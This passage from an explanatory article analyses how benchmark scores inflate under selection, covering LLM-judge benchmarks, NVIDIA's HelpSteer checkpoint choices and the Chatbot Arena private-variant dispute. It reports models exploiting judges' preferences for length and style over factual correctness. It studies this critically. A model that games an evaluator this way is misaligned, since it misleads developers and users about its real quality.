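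They also calculated how many models researchers could safely score on the same test. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard guarantee allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, before there is a 5% risk that at least one score is wrong by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the models' similarity raises the limit about fourfold. The guarantee is much weaker when earlier scores influence which models are tested next.

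### Small datasets and adaptive searches

Other evidence is less comforting. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier projects, mostly random searches or searches over fixed grids of settings. They looked for cases in which a search replaced an earlier model with one that scored higher on validation data but worse on separate test data.

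There was no such loss in about 60% of runs, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which there was almost nothing to gain from tuning. Losses were more common with small datasets, and going from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of any loss. With 500 examples, a simple split left only 100 for validation. The imagined support team's 400 questions fall within the range the researchers studied, so the team shouldn't assume that the results for CIFAR-10's 11,000 test images apply to its own evaluation.

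Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two versions of Bayesian optimisation, an adaptive method that uses earlier scores to predict which settings to try next. The adaptive searches had 9% and 21% higher odds of a loss, but their losses were about a quarter smaller when measured as a share of what tuning could have gained. A related 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues, as summarised by Schneider and colleagues, found that Bayesian optimisation produced more inflated validation scores than random search but slightly better models. Adaptive search may therefore make a score less trustworthy without making the choice worse, at least when an algorithm adjusts numerical settings and the data are labelled.

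### From correct labels to a judge

The main reason for caution in applying these results to an LLM judge is that classifiers are scored against labels. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, so it can't score higher by sounding confident or writing at length. Tuning on such a test can exploit noise, but there are almost no stylistic preferences to exploit.

A classifier can raise its test score a little by learning the habits of whoever produced the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020) collected new labels for the original ImageNet validation images and allowed several correct labels per image. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised everything in them but chose at random among the correct names would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading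 models matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had evidently learned which name the labelling procedure favoured.

This habit had begun to distort measured progress. Among the less accurate half of the models, a one-point gain on the old labels came with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. The rebuilt ImageNet test could not have revealed this, because Recht and colleagues had deliberately copied the original labelling procedure. But Beyer and colleagues don't establish that selection was responsible, since models could have learned the habit from their training labels.

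An LLM judge's bias could easily be much stronger, and the Delft method would not detect it. If the support team used each half of its 400 questions to choose a system prompt, the same judge would grade both halves, so any bias toward long replies would affect both scores and cancel out of the gap between them.

The Delft searches were also smaller, with 30 configurations against the support team's 108 candidates, but the best-of-n formula would predict only about a quarter more inflation from noise if the team had scored all 108 as a single batch. The way each group chose what to try matters more. The Delft researchers drew their settings at random, so one model's score didn't affect what they tried next, whereas the support team's engineer read the judge's grades and wrote 2,000 training examples to match them.

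## Choosing chat-model checkpoints by MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

In 2023 and 2024, many developers of chat models measured progress with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks on which a version of GPT-4 grades the answers. MT-Bench began as a way to compare finished chat assistants, and other teams later used it to decide which checkpoints to keep. AlpacaEval, by contrast, began as a quick test during the development of Alpaca, an early open chat model, and then became a public leaderboard. The GPT-4 judges are now several generations old, so these results are historical, but some teams still choose checkpoints by a judge's grades, as the PragReST project did in 2026.

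### How the benchmarks produce a score

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

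For mathematics, reasoning and coding, the judge also sees a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference. It also reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and lists "fast iterations" among the benefits of using such a judge. The paper warns that a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two models, which are the differences a team needs to detect when choosing between neighbouring checkpoints.

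AlpacaEval compares pairs of answers instead of grading each one separately. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of responses and gives the probability p that it prefers the tested model's response.

win rate = 100 × average of p over the 805 instructions

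The baseline therefore scores 50% against itself. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) cites a price of about $24 to evaluate one model this way. That is cheap for a finished model, but evaluating a hundred checkpoints would cost about $2,400.

Arena-Hard, from 2024, uses 500 difficult prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, more than half of them about coding. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice per prompt, swapping the order of the answers, and the 1,000 verdicts determine the model's win rate.

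### NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models

In *HelpSteer2* (June 2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA released about 10,000 pairs of answers with human ratings, trained a reward model on them and used it to train several chat models based on Llama 3 70B. They used MT-Bench as "a validation metric for checkpoint selection" and also reported it as their main measure of helpfulness. Their best model scored 8.28, compared with 8.16 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 70B.

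In October, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) again used MT-Bench for both purposes in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this time starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), PPO and REINFORCE. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning methods that train on the reward model's scores.

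The number of candidates depends on how many settings the researchers tried and how often they saved a checkpoint. The KL penalty in the table penalizes divergence from the starting model.

| Search | Settings tried | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 4 learning rates, 2 KL penalties | about 15 |
| HelpSteer2, PPO | 5 learning rates, 5 KL penalties | 16 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, DPO | 6 combinations | about 21 |
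| HelpSteer2-Preference, PPO (first round) | 75 combinations | about 28 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, REINFORCE | 8 combinations | at least 19 |

A single DPO search in the second project could therefore produce about 126 checkpoints, slightly more than the imaginary support team's 108 candidates. Wang and colleagues may not have used MT-Bench to choose among all of them, because they mention it only for choosing checkpoints and don't say which score they used to choose the learning rate and penalty.

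The PPO search was also adaptive, because the researchers started the second round from the best checkpoint of the first, at step 26 of 57. The second round therefore began with whatever traits, good or bad, had raised that checkpoint's selection score.

REINFORCE gave the best results. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 8.22 to 8.98 and its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, which put it first on Arena-Hard on 1 October 2024. Arena-Hard's questions differ from MT-Bench's, but its judge is an earlier version of the same GPT-4 Turbo model, so a judge's preference that raised a checkpoint's score on one benchmark could easily raise it on the other. The team cautioned that GPT-4 Turbo was generally considered weaker than some of the models it was judging and might be unable to grade them adequately.

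The NVIDIA researchers also selected their reward model by a benchmark score. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and tests whether a reward model scores the better one higher. For each run, the team tested the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the best. For a reward model that rates five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, they also searched about four million combinations of weights for the best one. With those weights, the model scored 92.4%, below the 93.0% of a simpler model that rated only helpfulness. Searching many candidates evidently adds little selection pressure when they all reweight the same five ratings.

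### Selecting on separate instructions

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) is a cleaner example because it kept the selection questions separate from the final test. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B and, after each pass through the training data, had it respond to a set of held-out instructions. They chose the checkpoint from the eleventh pass, which had the highest length-controlled win rate on those instructions. This is a version of AlpacaEval's score that corrects for answer length. The chosen checkpoint scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval, close to the best checkpoint's 30.84%.

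Validation loss would have picked the second pass, which scored only 16.5%. OpenAI had reported the same problem with validation loss when it trained InstructGPT. Both Mistral checkpoints came from one training run, so the 13-point gap is entirely due to which one the team kept. This is good evidence that the choice of selection rule can matter a lot. But the gap doesn't measure how much better the answers were, because the team used the same kind of score to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it.

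Clear examples from 2025 are harder to find. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which continues the HelpSteer series, the researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps, evaluated each one, and tested their models on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and another LLM-judged benchmark, WildBench. This fits the earlier practice, but it doesn't establish that they chose a checkpoint by a judge's score. Salinas and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Tülu 3, another open family of models, as projects that used LLM judges to select training recipes. However, the uses they then describe, picking the best of several answers and labelling preference data, affect how a model is trained rather than which checkpoint is chosen.

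Arena-Hard has taken over much of AlpacaEval's role in comparing strong models because its harder prompts separate them better when the judge is strong enough. The judges have also changed. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of open models, prompts and settings for judges that agree with human votes, and found some that were more accurate and cheaper than older judges. By 2026, Landesberg was testing GPT-5.2 as a judge.

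### How much of the gain was luck

MT-Bench separates good models poorly. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares more than a dozen ways of training on preferences. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.3 on MT-Bench before this training. After training on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, it scored 8.2 with DPO and 8.0 with SimPO, a popular alternative. The researchers noted that the methods differed much less on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

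When checkpoints differ little in true quality, the choice between them depends more on sampling noise. Suppose the difference between two checkpoints' grades on the same question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over 160 answers, the difference between their average grades would have a standard error of about 0.12. If 126 such checkpoints were equally good, the winner's score would overstate its true level by about 0.22 points on average.

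NVIDIA's best HelpSteer2 model led Meta's by only 0.12 points, which could easily be luck. In the second project, the three versions of DPO gained between 0.36 and 0.52 points on MT-Bench, and luck could explain a good part of those gains. Their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates also rose by two to three points. But on Arena-Hard, all three scored about three points below their starting model, a drop only slightly larger than the margin of error.

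Luck can't explain most of the REINFORCE model's 0.76-point gain, especially since its score on Arena-Hard, which uses different questions, rose by 29 points. The part that luck doesn't explain must come from better answers or from a closer match to the judge's preferences.

### Length as a taste

The best-documented bias of these judges is toward long answers. AlpacaEval launched with this bias known but uncorrected, because the people in its data showed a similar preference. Once it became a leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the bias far beyond what human preferences would have rewarded.

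Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by adding an instruction to the prompt, either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% with no added instruction, 64.3% when asked for detail, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

To correct for length, they fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions:

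P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γ)

Here σ is the same function as in the reward model formula, and θ measures the tested model's quality relative to the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ. Setting Δ to zero gives an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long, and averaging this over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

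| Model | Win rate when concise → detailed | Gap | Length-controlled win rate when concise → detailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% → 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% → 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% → 33.8% | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% → 22.0% | 6.2 |

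The correction removed about three quarters of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. In percentage points, it did much less for the other models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measured the spread relative to each model's score, which makes the improvement look more consistent. By that measure, the spread fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

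The correction also brought the scores closer to human votes, raising their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, climbed 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models trained on preferences fell by eight. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias, but the rankings alone don't establish whether their developers did so through training, selection or both.

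The length correction does not remove all of the effect of answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey requests for answers of a given length. As the requested length varied, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A developer who tried several lengths and kept the best could gain up to six percentage points without changing the weights. Smaller judges may be even easier to exploit. Salinas and colleagues found that, with the prompt and model family they tested, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

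NVIDIA's results show that choosing by MT-Bench doesn't always lead to longer answers. The REINFORCE model's answers were 27% longer than its starting model's, but the standard DPO model's were 13% shorter, even though its MT-Bench score also rose. Wang and colleagues took the REINFORCE model's high length-controlled win rate of 57.6% as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. This is reasonable evidence, but the length correction is too incomplete to make it conclusive.

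### When the judge's preferences don't match other tests

Feuer and colleagues tested whether models that a judge prefers also do better on measures that don't use a judge. They compared the rankings of eight leading models on several benchmarks. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Because eight models are a small sample, they also assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 152,380 items from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. They concluded that judges' preferences did not correlate with any of these three.

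Judges then graded style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately, and also gave an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdict, because each judge gave all the grades itself and a good answer may well be both correct and well written.

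The next experiment is more convincing because the researchers edited the answers directly, changing one feature at a time. They used the responses of the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

| Change to every answer | Drop in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o mini made the changes in wording, length and tone without altering or removing any factual claims. The judge still penalized brevity almost five times as heavily as factual errors. A team using this judge to choose a checkpoint could easily pick one that makes a serious mistake in every answer over one that is accurate but terse.

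The judge in this experiment was also GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to save money, and a stronger model might catch more errors. But *JudgeBench* (2024) tested the full GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt on difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and its accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% depending on the category.

Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered prompts with questions from popular Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend on which questions were used, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward style, because a judge that rewards style will do so on Reddit questions too.

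Wang and colleagues found similar signs of a judge's preferences in RewardBench, where some of the correct labels came from people and others from GPT-4. They compared their best reward model with a rival, Skywork, on the benchmark's hardest chat questions. Theirs was within 2.2 points of Skywork on the parts people labelled, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts GPT-4 labelled. They suggested that Skywork had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data. Anyone choosing between the two by total score on these questions would have picked Skywork, mostly because it agreed more with GPT-4's labels.

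The team also gave its REINFORCE model three tests with answer keys. While its Arena-Hard score rose by 29 points, its score on GSM8K (school mathematics) fell from 91.6% to 90.9%, a drop too small to mean much. Its score rose from 82.2% to 82.4% on MMLU (general knowledge) and from 80.5% to 83.5% on HumanEval (programming). The researchers reasonably took these results as a sign that training had not damaged the model's existing abilities. The results also show that a model can win far more comparisons while barely improving on questions with a definite answer, although much of what people want from a chat assistant doesn't involve such questions.

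### Separating selection from training

A model may score well with a judge because of how its developers trained it, which checkpoint they kept, or both. NVIDIA's papers allow some comparisons because the team applied the same selection rule to models trained in different ways. In the first project, both DPO and PPO raised the MT-Bench score, but their effects on TruthfulQA differed. This benchmark tests whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions. DPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 60.3% to 63.2%, whereas PPO lowered it to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues suspected that PPO lowered the score because the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions. The difference between the two models probably comes from training, though choosing by MT-Bench did not prevent PPO's decline.

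Answer length also appears to have depended on training. In the second project, the researchers trained one PPO model with the new reward model and another with the older one from HelpSteer2. Their MT-Bench scores were nearly identical, 8.74 and 8.71, but the first model's answers averaged 1,843 characters and the second's 1,506. The reward model is the most likely cause of the difference, although the first model also had a second round of training.

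None of this shows how much selection added, because the researchers' tables of results leave out the checkpoints they rejected. Selection could even have limited some of the harm done by training. For example, the team kept step 26 of a 57-step run, discarding more than half of that round's training on the reward model's scores. If the later steps were exploiting flaws in the reward model, selecting by MT-Bench may have helped to avoid them.

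The studies of judges' preferences can't separate the two influences either. Feuer and colleagues compared finished models whose developers had used different data, training methods and selection rules. The gap in *Instruct-SkillMix* isolates the effect of selection, but only on the kind of score used to choose the checkpoint.

To isolate the effect, a team could have the judge choose one of the saved checkpoints from a single run, then compare that checkpoint with the last one on tests with answer keys and in blind human ratings. Chang and colleagues did something similar with mathematics questions. The extra cost would be small for a team that has already saved the checkpoints.

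A checkpoint can also be chosen without an LLM judge. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) held out a quarter of its preference pairs. For each pair, it checked whether training had made the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, after adjusting for length, and it kept the checkpoint that met this test on the largest share of pairs. This rule avoids an LLM judge's preferences but still depends on those of whoever labelled the pairs. It also measures how probable the model finds existing answers rather than how good its own answers are, so it may share the weakness that made validation loss a poor guide for *Instruct-SkillMix*.

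## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses human voters as its judge, so it shows the effects of selection without the peculiarities of an LLM judge. Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model there under code names, see how each one scores, and release whichever they prefer. In 2025, a group of researchers argued publicly with the site's operators about whether this practice inflates scores.

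### How votes become a rating

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one before learning the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. The site grew out of a university project in 2023 and had collected about three million votes by the spring of 2025. Its operator, then called LMArena, is now called Arena.

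The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes:

P(model i beats model j) = σ(β_i − β_j)

This is the same formula that reward models use, applied to whole models instead of single answers. Two models don't need to meet directly, since their results against common opponents link them. The site then converts the strengths to a more readable scale:

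Arena score = 1000 + (400/ln 10)·β

Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead on this scale wins about 64% of votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

Each score contains sampling noise from the votes a model happened to get. In evenly matched battles, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The public ranking accounts for this uncertainty, so a lead of a few points doesn't necessarily put one model above another.

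Companies care a great deal about Chatbot Arena rankings. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the rankings were influencing judgments about billions of dollars of investment.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many variants companies were testing in private. The researchers came from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so its researchers had a commercial interest in the answer.

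Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script began each battle by asking the models who they were. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles shouldn't have affected the ratings.

The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the leaderboard for models that can read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. Meta ran these tests shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April.

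Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify it. Some of LMArena's own test systems replied that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify 14 other private models. They also had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't tell how much Meta's 27 variants differed or how Meta chose among them, and therefore how much selection pressure the testing applied.

### The case that private testing inflates scores

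The statistical objection is a version of the winner's curse. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. If a company tests several variants and publishes only the best result, the published score is the highest of several noisy estimates. Singh and colleagues proved that its expected value is higher than that of a single submission, unless the estimates don't vary.

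They also simulated two families of models. The models in family A were slightly weaker on average than those in family B, but A's developer tested several and published the best, while B's developer submitted only one. A finished higher on the leaderboard. This shows that B's developer was at a disadvantage, but not that the ranking was wrong, since A's best variant may really have been better than the one model B's developer submitted.

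Another simulation estimated how much a company gains by testing more variants. A revised preprint of the paper gives two figures that don't agree. A summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The formula in the appendix supports the smaller figure:

expected gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln n)

Here n is the number of variants, σ_noise is the standard error of one variant's score, and σ_true is the spread of the variants' true scores (the scores they would reach after unlimited votes). In the appendix's example, σ_true is 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The formula gives a gain of about 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for 10. For 10 variants to give a gain of 100 points, σ_true would have to be about 46 points.

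The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft, because LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the simulation as showing a 100-point gain. The abstract of the final version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gives no figure for the simulated gain, and neither do the slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for the conference.

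Even 51 points is a little high, because √(2 ln n) overestimates the expected maximum for small numbers of candidates. The exact best-of-n calculation gives about 39 points for 20 variants and 32 for 10.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models in March 2025. One test used two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were identical. The other used two checkpoints of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. The numbers after each ± are the distances from the score to the two ends of its confidence interval.

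| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different checkpoints of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The researchers used only two models in each test to avoid wasting voters' time. They concluded that a company can gain an advantage even by submitting the same model twice, and a larger one by submitting variants that differ.

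The first result is consistent with chance, as expected for identical models. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap was somewhat larger than chance would produce on average. Keeping the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

The intervals in the second test also overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. Two equally good models would score 38 or more points apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one checkpoint to the other.

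### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. LMArena objected that the simulated gain had nothing to do with the real Arena, because the researchers had drawn scores from a normal distribution and found the highest, so the result depended on a variance they had chosen arbitrarily. It also pointed out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, and said there was no evidence that their rankings would differ.

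LMArena simulated many identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, and found that the winner's score would be inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, this bias is proportional to √(ln M/n) for M variants with n votes each, so it shrinks as votes accumulate. The site keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, and because these votes played no part in choosing the model, the bias eventually disappears.

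The most important objection is about what should count as bias. If a company's variants differ in their true scores, choosing the one that scores highest gives the public a model that voters really prefer. LMArena argued that this is what a benchmark is for, and that the researchers had wrongly combined this benefit with the effect of luck.

LMArena also rejected the accusation of favouritism. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Like Cohere, LMArena has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

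### How far the two sides really disagree

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena give similar estimates of the inflation from sampling noise. In a separate calculation for identical variants, the paper's appendix puts the inflation at 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Using the exact expected maximum instead of the approximation lowers this to about 14 points, close to LMArena's 11.

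The larger figures come from assuming that the variants really differ. With a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, noise accounts for about 9% of the variance in scores. The best of 20 variants would lead the average variant by about 39 points, with fewer than 4 of those points due to luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead an inflated score, while LMArena counts only the part due to luck as bias. LMArena's usage seems better if the question is whether the leaderboard accurately measures how much voters like a model.

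LMArena is right that the 20-point spread among variants of the same model was an assumption, but the live test offers some support for it. After subtracting the expected noise, the 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B checkpoints suggests a true spread of about 24 points. This evidence is weak, since it comes from one pair of checkpoints that the researchers had picked because they were different.

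LMArena is also right that fresh votes reduce the bias, though they do so gradually if the site pools them with the old ones. Suppose a model was chosen on 3,000 votes that overstated its score by 11 points. After 2,000 fresh votes, the pooled score would still be about 6.6 points too high. Reducing the overstatement to one point would take about 30,000 fresh votes. Discarding the votes used for selection would remove the bias at once, but the score would be noisier until enough new votes arrived.

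### What fresh votes leave behind

LMArena argues that choosing the model with the highest true score gives the public the best model, but this holds only if true score and quality are the same. A model's true Arena score is the rating it would get after unlimited votes from the same sort of people asking the same sort of questions. Like an LLM judge's score without the noise, it includes taste as well as quality.

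Suppose that quality and taste contribute equally to the 20-point spread in true scores, so that each has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a company chooses the best of 27 variants after 3,000 votes each, its lead over the average variant divides like this:

| Part of the winner's lead | Lead when chosen | Lead on fresh votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 19 points | 19 points |
| Voters' taste | 19 points | 19 points |
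| Sampling noise | 4 points | 0 points |
| Total | 42 points | 38 points |

A fresh set of votes would reproduce nine tenths of the lead, even though less than half of that lead comes from quality. The equal split is only an illustration. If voters' preferences matched quality perfectly, all 38 points would be a real improvement.

Human voters avoid some of the problems of LLM judges. They don't belong to the same model family as any of the candidates, and a phrase that exploits a flaw in one LLM won't fool thousands of different people in the same way. But a voter usually reads two answers once, may not know enough to check the facts, and doesn't have to live with the consequences of bad advice, so they could easily reward an answer for being fluent, friendly or confident. Averaging many votes reduces the effect of individual tastes, but doesn't remove a preference that most voters share.

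The voters and their questions also don't represent every use of a model. According to Singh and colleagues, the site attracts many developers and limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A company that chooses a model by its Arena score is partly selecting for how well it suits this audience.

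New votes sometimes involve repeated questions. The researchers looked at about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received through the site. On average, about a fifth of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A variant that handles a popular riddle well would keep that advantage with new voters. But the mix of questions also changes over the years. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that suits today's voters may suit later ones less well.

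People's preferences are a reasonable standard for a chat assistant's tone or clarity, which users can judge for themselves, but a much less convincing one for medical advice or computer code, where an answer can please the reader and still be wrong. LMArena took roughly the view that preferences are the right standard for chat assistants in general, since their purpose is to be useful and pleasant to people. The Decoder quotes it as saying that it would be "a positive thing" if testing helped models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

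### What else private testing provides

Each privately tested variant gives a company prompts from real users as well as a score, and the company can study these prompts when deciding what to build next. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Until at least 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed the site to give the developer of an unreleased model a sample of up to 20% of the votes on that model.

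Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data could be by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They varied only the share of Arena conversations in the training data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data did not improve MMLU performance.

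LMArena fairly objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result didn't show that a model would gain votes from people. The experiment also tested training, not selection. But it shows that Arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge. A company could also use the same data less directly, for example to decide how to weight its other data sources. Over several rounds of testing, that would be an adaptive search, which can apply much more selection pressure than a single choice among 27 variants.

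### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A few weeks before this dispute, Meta had released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, had risen to second place on the leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, users were confused because Maverick didn't seem as good as some of the models ranked below it. One explanation was that Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users had access to.

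In a statement that April, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version in second place, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published the results of more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site, and promised to change its rules. Later that month, LMArena said in its response to Singh and colleagues that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other developers.

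Part of the problem was that the score belonged to an experimental version, not the model users could get. More votes would only have made that score more precise. Users' complaints about the public version don't show that voters misjudged the experimental one, which may have been better at conversation.

Luck in the votes may have contributed a little to the experimental version's high score. If Meta had picked the best of 27 identical variants after 2,000 votes each, the chosen variant's score would have been about 16 points too high on average. But Meta had adapted the experimental version to people's preferences, and new voters would presumably have liked it for the same reasons. It isn't clear how much of the score came from this customisation and how much from choosing among private variants.

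### Correcting for style

The Arena has a partial remedy for voters' tastes, called style control. Arena explains that the Bradley–Terry model can be extended to account for other features of an answer. In its simplest form, the extended model is:

P(model i beats model j) = σ(β_i − β_j + γ·(s_i − s_j))

Here, s measures a feature of each answer's style, such as its length or the number of headings and lists, and γ measures how much that feature affects votes. Fitting γ and the strengths together gives an estimate of how the models would rank if their answers had the same style. For example, if a model's formatting typically adds 0.2 to the expression in brackets, the model would win 55% of votes against an equally strong model with plainer answers. The correction would lower its score by about 35 points.

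Style control works like AlpacaEval's correction for length and has similar limits. It can only remove the effect of features that someone has measured, such as length and headings. Flattery and unwarranted confidence are hard to count, so a company that chooses among its variants by the style-controlled score will still favour whichever of these voters like. The correction can also remove too much, because no one can tell from the votes alone how often a longer answer won on its substance.

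### The rules in 2026

Private testing is still an accepted practice on the site. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Arena now tells visitors that their votes can "directly influence which models move forward".

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated 30 April) lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model, as long as the site has room. Each variant appears under an anonymous label until its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the variant. Developers can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

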